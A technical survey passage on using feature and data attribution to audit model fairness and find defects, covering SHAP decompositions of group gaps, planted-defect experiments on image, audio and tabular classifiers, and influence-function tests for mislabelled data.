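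The model uses the brand score, which is not itself faulty, to tell men from women and so reproduces the missing defaults. To check this, the guide adds sex to the model as an input. The gap attributed to the brand score then moves to sex, while the gap attributed to job history stays there. This lets an analyst distinguish a fault in the labels from a fault in a feature, at least in a simulation this simple.

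The method misses other faults. If the labels omit some of the women's defaults and no feature is correlated with sex, the decomposition doesn't detect the error. If reported income accounts for a gap, the method can't show whether women's incomes are really lower or the records are wrong, as the guide says. Correcting faulty records would make the model more accurate and more equal, but if the incomes really differ, someone has to decide how much that difference should count.

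### Scores and approvals

A lender's customers care about being approved, not about their average score. Changing the cut-off in the lending example shows that the two can differ a great deal.

| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in approvals | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 0.2 |
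| 0.9 | 40% | 15% | 25 points | 0.2 |

Postcode accounts for a gap of 0.2 in every row, even the first, where the lender approves everyone.

The guide measures the gap for the simulated loans in log-odds, so bars of the same length on the chart can stand for very different changes in risk. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a default risk of 50% to 62%, but a risk of 5% only to 8%.

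Begley and colleagues decompose gaps in predicted probability instead. They multiply each person's output by a number that is positive for one group and negative for the other, chosen so that the average product over the whole population equals the gap. They compute Shapley values for this product. The results match Lundberg's if both methods start from the same output. They also extend the approach to equal error rates.

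The attributions add up to the gap in approval rates between the two groups only if the model approves each person with a probability equal to their score. It would then approve 67% of group A and 47% of group B, a gap of 20 points. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, the gap is 50 points.

Averages can also hide a disparity completely. A lender might score applicants by adding two test results, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In group A the two results always match, so half score 2 and half score −2. In group B they always differ, so everyone scores 0. Each feature has the same distribution of SHAP values in both groups, so the decomposition gives each feature a gap of zero. But with a cut-off of 1, the lender would approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

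*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states the general result that a model can satisfy demographic parity even when some feature's SHAP values are related to group, and can violate it even when each feature's SHAP values are unrelated to group. The borrowers with offsetting errors come close to illustrating the first case, and the two test results illustrate the second.

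Two lines of later work try to close these gaps. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues directly decompose quantities such as the approval rate or the rate of correct approvals. They calculate the quantity for each group, divide each group's figure among the features, and compare the results. They also provide a statistical test of whether a feature contributes differently in the two groups.

The framework helps distinguish between ways to narrow an approval gap between men and women. If income raises approvals for both sexes but more for men, reducing its weight narrows the gap by lowering approvals for everyone. If marital status raises approvals for men and lowers them for women, reducing its weight raises approvals for women and lowers them for men. A planner who doesn't want to make women worse off might prefer to reduce the weight of marital status.

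Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied five attribution rules, including the Shapley value, to census data on income. Under most of the rules, age and working hours appeared to disadvantage women, while marital status appeared to disadvantage men. Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major source of the gap between men and women in the same kind of data. The methods differ, so both calculations may be correct, but a company deciding what to do about marital status could draw opposite conclusions from them.

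The other line of work considers all of a person's attributions together. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), which Ferrara's thesis includes, trains a second model to guess a person's group from the SHAP values alone. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first model fails the test. This would catch the two test results, if the second model can learn that matching values indicate group A. Passing is also a strong result, because SHAP values add up to the score. If their joint distribution is the same in both groups, the distribution of scores is also the same, and so are the approval rates at any single cut-off.

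The test is strict, however. The postcode formula in the lending example fails it, because guessing group A for everyone whose postcode has a positive attribution, and group B for everyone else, would be right 75% of the time. A formula that used only income would also fail if the two groups had different incomes, however well income predicted repayment. Ferrara defines equal treatment as the absence of any direct or indirect dependence on group, which is broader than the usual legal idea of disparate treatment. Anyone who thinks some differences between groups are legitimate grounds for a decision would need another test.

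### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

The lender's SHAP values are exact, but many explanations only approximate a model, and the approximation may be worse for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this for four explanation methods on four datasets by checking how often the simple model behind an explanation gave the same answer as the model it explained. The table shows their results for LIME explanations of neural networks, in percentage points.

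| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 5 racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Earning over $50,000 | Men and women | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Dying in intensive care | Men and women | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps were very large for the first two datasets and small for the others. LIME's linear summaries can match logistic regression more easily, and for those models no gap in the same measures exceeded 2.4 points. Global surrogates also had gaps. On the bar exam data, a surrogate decision tree matched the neural network 11.5 points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average. The group with the least faithful explanations wasn't always a minority.

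SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but SHAP values always add up to the prediction, so they pass this check by construction. They can still mislead people about what would happen if a feature changed, as the flat and sloped models showed. Gaps did appear when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features in the explanation, as people often do to make it easier to read.

These gaps matter for anyone who judges a model's fairness from a surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

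gap in the surrogate − gap in the model = average error in group 1 − average error in group 2

where each gap is the difference in approval rates between group 1 and group 2, and an error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. Suppose a model approves 60% of both groups. A surrogate copies it perfectly for the first group but wrongly refuses 10% of the second. The surrogate approves 60% and 50%, so a fair model looks unfair. If the surrogate's mistakes in the second group were half refusals and half approvals, they would cancel out and the rates would match, although the surrogate would be no more accurate for that group. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of the errors as well as how common they are.

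Someone with a stake in the outcome can also produce explanations that make an unfair model look fair. But as Deck and colleagues point out, auditors can compare approval rates without an explanation.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by giving more weight to the cases that LIME's simple models got wrong. This helped on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network, but not on the reoffending data. Rebalancing the groups before fitting a surrogate tree had mixed results and sometimes widened the gap.

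They also simulated law school admissions and estimated that, with more than 60,000 applicants a year, unequal explanations could lead to over 200 wrong decisions. That figure is speculative because it assumes that admissions officers respond to explanations as participants did in an experiment on a different task.

Later work supports the finding that such gaps exist and suggests some causes. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues varied one condition at a time in simulations. The gaps between groups grew when the data shifted or when relevant features were missing, and they grew more for neural networks than for linear models. A company that checks its explanations only before launch could therefore miss a gap that develops as its customers change.

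### Models that process language

Attributions are harder to use for studying fairness in language models, because the input has no column for sex or race. The author of a message may belong to a group that the message never mentions. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, searched a large archive of language-processing research for articles that used explanations to uncover or investigate social bias. They found only a handful. All used feature attribution, and all but one applied it to just a few examples to illustrate a bias. Almost all the studies they discuss, including some from outside the search, concerned hate speech.

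Hate speech detection is a favourable case for attribution. Classifiers often flag harmless posts because they mention a particular group, and a word-by-word attribution can highlight the word responsible. But a few highlighted posts don't show how often this happens. A developer can measure that with an outcome test, by replacing the word in many posts and counting how many decisions change. Attribution is probably less helpful when a classifier does worse on a dialect such as African American English, since the cause may not be any single word.

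Attributions may also be better for one sex than the other. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six attribution methods on five older language models, four based on BERT and one GPT-2. Much of their data was pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". Every method could produce significantly different results for male and female sentences on measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. This was also true for models trained only on balanced data, so biased training data can't be the whole cause. With more than 1,600 pairs in a dataset, though, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter to a user.

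Language models now also write explanations for the people affected by a decision. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used five of them to turn SHAP values into letters for people whom other models had turned down. The decisions concerned credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission, with 100 people in each dataset. Van den Bulck and colleagues produced three versions of each letter, giving the language model the person's actual group for one, a different group for another, and no information about group for the third.

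The letters differed between groups on every dataset, for two reasons. The language models sometimes made plausible but false statements about particular feature values, and some groups had these values more often, so their letters were less faithful even when the model wasn't given the person's group. When the model was given the group, its letters sometimes explained less to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively.

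Withholding the group mostly removed the differences in tone and in how much the letters explained, but not those in faithfulness, which disappeared with a more faithful language model. Some of the comparisons involved very small groups; for example, only two of the 100 credit applicants were not foreign workers. But none of the decision models used a protected attribute, so a company could audit its decisions and SHAP values carefully and still send some groups worse explanations.

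## Experiments with planted defects in classifiers

Experiments with planted defects usually have three steps. First, the experimenter adds a fault, for example by pasting a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of one class. Second, the experimenter tests whether the trained model relies on the tag, without using an explanation method. This test is necessary because models sometimes ignore a planted signal, in which case an explanation that omits it is correct. Third, the experimenter computes explanations and checks whether they show the fault, or whether people notice the fault when they see the explanations.

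### Bamboo forests and wrong labels

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 feature attribution methods this way, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests as the animal paired with that background in training, so it clearly relied on the background.

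An ideal heat map for this network would cover the background and leave the animal blank. The researchers compared the real maps with this ideal using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient ideal, which weighted the background by the network's attribution for an empty scene. The researchers concluded that attribution can reveal this kind of fault. This was an easy case, though, because the background fills much of the picture and is simple to name.

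Mislabelled training images were harder to detect. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, trained a network on them, and compared its heat maps for the mislabelled images with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer would struggle to tell from a map that a label was wrong. This is unsurprising, because a heat map shows which pixels affected the output, and a network that has learned to call one particular dog a bird may still rely on the dog's pixels to do so.

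The researchers also damaged a network directly, replacing its trained weights with random ones from the top layer down. The maps from several methods hardly changed, including those from Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals when calculating gradients, and from a variant of the method that exposed the horse classifier's copyright tag. Such methods can't reveal a fault in layers that barely affect their maps.

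In the last part of the study, 54 people played quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
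| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly because they could see it naming the wrong breeds, even though heat maps are poor at revealing that fault. With the background model, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some of them still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people relied mainly on predictions, but noted that the participants may have known enough about dogs to spot mistakes unaided. People judging X-rays without medical training might rely more on the maps.

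### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers in the bamboo experiment knew what to look for, but Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around an engineer who receives a finished model without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. They used hand X-rays that the model sorted into five age categories, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur in one class of each dataset.

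To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they took images that lacked it and that the model assigned to other classes. They added the signal and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to the signal's class ÷ images tested

If 180 of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class. The spurious score is an outcome test that shows whether a model relies on a signal without needing any explanation, but only someone who already suspects the signal can use it.

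They then compared heat maps in four ways, again by structural similarity.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model on a tagged image; an ideal map marking only the tag | The method finds the tag |
| Unknown signal | Faulty and normal models on an untagged image | Nothing warns the engineer |
| False alarm | Faulty and normal models on a tagged image | The normal model looks as suspicious as the faulty one |
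| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model on a tagged image; an ideal map marking only the tag | The normal model seems to use the tag |

These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
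| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The top row shows that every method marks the tag at least moderately well. In the bottom row, however, the gradient map of a normal model still resembles the tag-only ideal at 0.56, even though that model ignores the tag. The faulty model's map scores 0.65, and an engineer with only one map would have to tell the two cases apart. This was impossible on the dog photographs, where the gradient map scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the normal one. Guided Backpropagation was best at marking a known tag but also gave the most false alarms.

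The row for unknown signals is harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the methods don't alert anyone to an unknown signal, even though by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' maps look quite different, a possible warning sign. Their conclusion is probably right, because the engineer has no normal model to compare with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. But the values aren't enough to establish this, because the table doesn't compare two normal networks trained from different random starting points, whose maps might differ just as much.

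The attribution methods failed to identify the blur. Even when the image contained it, no method scored above 0.21 for the known signal on hand X-rays, or above 0.35 on any dataset.

### Concept activation

A heat map can mark part of an image, but some defects, such as blur, are qualities of the whole image. Concept activation methods measure how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. The best-known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

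To test for a hospital tag, the user collects images with tags and images without them, runs both sets through the network and records the activity in one of its inner layers. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of recordings. Its weights θ give the direction in which the network's internal activity moves when a tag is present. For an image x and an output class k, the sensitivity to the concept is

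sensitivity = ∇ₕfₖ(x) · θ

where h is the layer's activity and fₖ is the score for class k. A positive value means that making the image's internal representation slightly more tag-like raises the score for that class. TCAV combines these values over many images into one score for the class. Adebayo and colleagues trained each linear classifier 100 times so that they could discard concepts that seemed important by chance.

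TCAV distinguished faulty models from normal ones when given the tag or the stripe as a concept. It could not do so for the blur, even when given blurred examples. It was also less prone to false alarms than attribution, since normal models did not score highly on the planted concepts.

The researchers then tested only the concepts a radiologist would think of: the finger joints, the forearm bones and the wrist. A model that relied on the tag had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of a normal model. TCAV can therefore test for reliance on a tag, but only if the user supplies the tag as a concept. Another method, ACE, is meant to avoid this by cutting images into segments and using those as concepts. In the researchers' check, it isolated the tag as a segment in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

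### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

The 2022 study also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the dog-breed classifier might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the others. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. They rated the model on the same five-point scale.

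| Shown | Normal model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the explanations led people who had not been warned to clearly reject the faulty model. Explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, but 3 is the middle of the scale. The influential images also lowered the normal model's rating, so they may only have made people more cautious. Among people who had been warned, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

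That last result is weaker than it looks, because with TCAV the faulty model's median was one point below the normal model's whether or not people had been warned. The warning lowered both medians by a point, which moved the faulty model into the range that counts as rejection, but the medians don't show that it helped people tell the two models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, however, and could miss a real improvement.

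### Patterns that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than the 2022 study suggests. One of their objections was that the study's measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and have no clear zero. In their test on a simple shape-recognition task, heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect maps scored 1.000. Such a small difference makes the measure hard to trust, at least for pictures like these. For full-size images, however, Adebayo and colleagues had found that the similarity of two random pictures was almost zero.

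Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human reader with a program. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict whether an explanation comes from a faulty model, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The classifier's accuracy is the score, and random guessing would give 50%.

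On a dataset of coloured 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time when it used Integrated Gradients maps. It did almost as well with images that had no planted signal and came from classes the signal had never affected, where people could see nothing unusual. On flatter, simpler shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with the same kind of map. Concept-based explanations gave lower accuracy overall, at 57% to 74%.

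The explanations therefore do contain information about the defect, and the claim that they don't change when the signal is unknown is too strong. But the classifier had learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and clean for that same signal. A company with such a collection would already know about the defect. The classifier also doesn't identify the signal, so a developer who trusted its result would still have to find out what was wrong.

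### Newer methods for images and sound

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 report that newer methods locate a planted shortcut, but most of these tests still rely on the experimenter's knowledge of it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to associate a coloured patch with dogs, and the method produced maps that marked the patch in the training images. To get these maps, the experimenters pasted the patch onto ships, which an engineer unaware of the patch wouldn't do. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), a new concept method's scores rose with the accuracy gap that a shortcut caused, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets, while an older concept method gave negative correlations. This is progress in faithfulness, but the correlations come from comparing models trained with 11 different amounts of the shortcut, and a developer usually has only one model.

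*Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a network made faulty by adding a white circle to every training image of sunglasses. The explanation program had been trained on the original network, and its first map for the faulty network highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses. The map shifted towards the circle only after the program was adjusted using the faulty network. A company that updates its model but not its explanation program could therefore miss a new shortcut.

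Another approach is to look for patterns across a whole dataset, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they grouped similar heat maps and found the aeroplane padding. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises most attribution analyses for lacking statistical tests at that level, and proposes ranking image regions by attribution and comparing the rankings across three models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that the original grouping method worked poorly on complex features and on datasets in which very few images broke the spurious pattern, which are the conditions where a model is most likely to learn a shortcut. They found explanations more useful for repairing a known fault, as correction methods that used them generally outperformed those that didn't.

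In the most convincing attempt at discovery, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They first checked which classifiers had learned the shortcut by testing them on recordings without the accompanying sound. Four of the five got significantly worse. The score of the classifier for liquids, trained on clips that also contained women's voices, fell from 0.85 to 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The fifth classifier, trained on dogs with ticking clocks, did not get significantly worse, so it served as a control.

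Their program then silenced short pieces of each recording to find which ones affected the output most, and kept the top tenth. Six audio-language models described the pieces it kept, and another language model looked for descriptions that recurred in one class but not the others. Without being told which sound to look for, the program reported "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" for three of the four shortcuts. For birds recorded in the wind it reported only "continuous sound", and it correctly reported no clock for the dogs. None of the planted sounds appeared in its reports on the classifiers trained without them.

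This result is better than any in the 2022 study, although it covers only five pairs of sounds. The reports also contained distractions. For the sound applause classifier, "beep" had more support than "applause", and "explosion" was also listed. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the beep was music cut off abruptly and that the explosion was the applause itself. An engineer who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate both.

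### Planted flaws in tabular models

Most planted-defect experiments use images, but many models that make decisions about people use tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for such data, concludes that no method is best in all conditions and recommends choosing one by measured accuracy instead of reputation.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a more direct test. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, one of each of four kinds for each of two outcomes, and made three flawed copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, by enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor. In the third, the predicted risk changed abruptly at an arbitrary value of a variable such as blood pressure. The language model GPT-6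 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions for inputs it chose.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula imitating each model, in effect a global surrogate, with an average R² of 0.976. But a typical formula had 128 terms, too many for a person to take in.

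The audits did much worse on false alarms. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a test that the two had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but very small, usually a tiny step in a model built from decision trees, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models, and on average it listed more problems for clean models than for flawed ones. Whether it reported a problem was therefore almost no help in judging whether a model was flawed. The order in which it listed problems was more useful, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits.

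A purpose-written script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The people who wrote it knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. It also used much the same measurements as the check, so its reports were very unlikely to fail. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also listed the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model or the script would find a kind that nobody had anticipated.

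### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a defect

When users want to confirm through attribution that a model relies on a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues advise them to explain images that contain the signal, and to explain the output for the class that the signal predicts. With TCAV, the user must supply the signal as a concept. Users can follow this advice only if they already suspect a specific signal.

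False alarms are also a bigger problem when an engineer is searching for unknown defects than when checking a suspected one. Suppose a method flags 80% of the signals a model relies on and 20% of those it ignores. If the engineer already thinks there is a 50% chance that the model relies on a particular signal, a flag raises that to 80%. But if the engineer screens 100 possible signals and the model relies on five of them, the method will flag four of those five and 19 of the other 95, so only about one flag in six will be correct.

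A developer who suspects a specific defect can often test for it directly, as the researchers did to establish which models were faulty. Explanations would be most useful for finding defects that no one suspects, but they have done worst at this.

Suspected shortcuts can also be identified from the training data, without explaining the model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted, in models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. A language model read training examples and proposed superficial patterns, such as the presence of a negative word, each written as a test that a computer could run. After statistical screening, the program edited sentences to remove a pattern while keeping their meaning, and measured whether the prediction shifted. It confirmed nine of ten patterns for one network, BERT, but only six for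 another, RoBERTa, trained on the same data. For models that classify reviews as positive or negative, it confirmed none. A list drawn from the data may omit shortcuts that the language model failed to identify.

People can still discover a defect by browsing heat maps, as Bach and colleagues did with the horses, if the images they look at contain the signal. The copyright tag was common enough that anyone looking through ten horse photographs would probably have seen it. If only one photograph in a hundred had carried the tag, the chance of seeing it in ten would have been about 10%.

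## Tracing errors to training examples: tests of data attribution

A developer who finds a wrong prediction can look for its cause in the training data instead of in a heat map. Data attribution estimates how the prediction would change if the model had never seen a given training example. The developer can use it without already suspecting tags, stripes or blurs. In the 2022 planted-defect study, however, seeing the most influential training images did not help people tell the faulty dog classifier from the normal one.

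### The influence function

Measuring each training example's effect by removing it and retraining the model would take 50,000 training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate these effects without retraining.

Training picks the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples,

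R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The parameters move by some small amount Δ to a new minimum, where the slope is again zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The slope of R was zero at θ̂, and close to θ̂ it changes by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply R curves in each direction. Ignoring products of small quantities leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. Removing the example takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and

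Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

An example therefore has a large influence if it pulls hard on the parameters and the other examples do little to resist. The effect on the loss for a test case follows from the chain rule:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test case, θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that removing the example would make the test prediction worse.

The estimate can be checked by hand when the model is just an average. Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the model predicts a single number θ, and the loss is ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the average, 6. The gradient for the example 20 is 6 − 20 = −14 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated effect of removing 20 is −14 ÷ 5 = −2.8. The average actually falls from 6 to 2.5, a change of −3.5.

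The estimate is too small because it removes the number 20's contribution to the gradient but keeps its share of the curvature. Removing both means dividing by 4 instead of 5, which gives the true change, −3.5. The error is negligible in larger datasets; with 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small. The estimates still rank the five numbers correctly, because each is 0.8 of the true change.

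Influence estimates for deep networks have errors that more data won't remove. A deep network's loss can have many minima and its curvature varies, whereas the loss for an average has one minimum and the same curvature everywhere. Developers also usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so the slope isn't zero, although the derivation assumes it is. And the Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so users have to approximate its effect.

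Koh and Liang found that influence estimates for logistic regression closely matched the results of retraining on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a small network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 among the 100 most influential examples.

### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang also planted a defect in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data on about 20,000 patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

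The cause wasn't obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child and calculated the influence of every training example, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

This result is encouraging because a developer could have done the same starting from only a wrong prediction. But the case was favourable, since the model was simple and a handful of examples caused the fault. Comparing error rates by age would have revealed that the model did badly on children, but the influence scores also showed why.

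### Retraining, curvature and gradient tracing

The main rivals to influence functions either retrain more or avoid the Hessian. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training process itself. Whenever training uses an example, the parameters move, and the loss on a test case rises or falls. TracIn estimates the total effect from a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

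influence = Σ η × ∇L(training example) · ∇L(test case)

where the sum covers the checkpoints and η is the step size at each.

| Method | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one example and retrain | One training run per example | Chance differences between runs |
| Retrain on many random subsets | Many training runs | Too few runs to separate the examples' effects |
| Influence functions | Approximating the inverse Hessian | Assumes training reached a minimum |
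| TracIn | Gradients for every example at each checkpoint | Skips the steps between checkpoints |

Removing a training example doesn't always show whether it contributed to an error, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. If a clerk enters the same wrong record twice, deleting only one copy may change almost nothing, even though the two together caused the error. TracIn would attribute the error to both copies.

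### Finding mislabelled examples

A developer can search for wrong labels by calculating each example's self-influence, its estimated effect on its own loss. A mislabelled example tends to have a high score because the other examples don't support its label. In the averaging example, removing the value 20 would raise its own loss by an estimated 14² ÷ 5 = 39.2, compared with 5 for the value 1.

The losses are 98 for the number 20 and 12.5 for the number 1. Self-influence is the loss multiplied by 0.4, so ranking by loss gives the same order with much less computation. In models with many features, the rankings can differ because self-influence also depends on how many other examples counteract the change.

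Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the "spam" labels in a set of 4,147 training emails. Over 40 repeats with logistic regression, inspecting emails in order of influence found the flipped labels faster than inspecting them by loss or at random.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a larger test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They changed 10% of the labels to the wrong category to which a trained model assigned the highest probability. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) used a subset of CIFAR-10 to compare influence functions with a method that measures how much each example's loss changes when the model is changed.

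| Test | Method | Share of data inspected | Share of wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | TracIn | 20% | Over 80% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Influence functions | 20% | Under 50% |
| *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* | Loss comparison | First 300 images | Over 80% |
| *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* | Influence functions | 75% | About 80% |

Inspecting 20% of the data at random would find about 20% of the errors, so influence functions helped in the first test but barely helped in the second. Even with TracIn, a person would have to inspect many images, because 20% of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 photographs. Pruthi and colleagues applied both methods to only the last layer of the network on CIFAR-10, but TracIn also did better on MNIST, where they used every layer.

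Influence functions are less useful for finding wrong labels when the images are harder. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that they found over 90% of wrong labels on MNIST with under 1% false alarms, but separated right and wrong labels much less well on chest X-rays. In *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) switched 20% of the labels in three image datasets. The chance that influence functions ranked a random wrong label above a random right one was 73% for dog breeds, 78% for birds and 84% for hand X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing.

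*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a manual check for naturally occurring label errors. Of the 20 examples with the highest self-influence, 16 had wrong or ambiguous labels. Such a list is useful to a reviewer, but the check doesn't measure how many errors ranked lower.

### Ranking by loss and other cheap methods

Studies disagree about how well ranking by loss works. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) calls it a "simple but effective baseline", while Adebayo found it ineffective. The stage of training probably explains part of the disagreement, because a large network first learns patterns that many examples share and later memorises the exceptions, including wrong labels.

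Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels, about 39% of which were wrong. After two passes through the data, the network disagreed with 39.5% of its training labels. After 40 passes it disagreed with only 0.6%, so its predictions were no longer useful for detecting wrong labels.

Memorisation also makes self-influence worse at finding wrong labels. For a network that classifies by probability, the gradient for an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. When the network has memorised a wrong label and p reaches 0.999, this factor is only 0.001. Self-influence uses the gradient twice, so it shrinks faster than the gradient does. On these photographs, loss and self-influence ranked a randomly chosen mislabelled photograph above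 a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 73% to 76% of the time.

Li and colleagues therefore ignore the gradient's size and look at its pattern across the network's parameters, flagging an example if the pattern would fit better under another label. This raised the figure to between 94% and 96%, and checking 5,000 images took about 14 seconds. TracIn came close on average across 22 datasets and settings, but it needs checkpoints. Confident learning, which trains four more models to predict examples they have not seen, did about as well in a comparison across 11 settings but took about 23 minutes.

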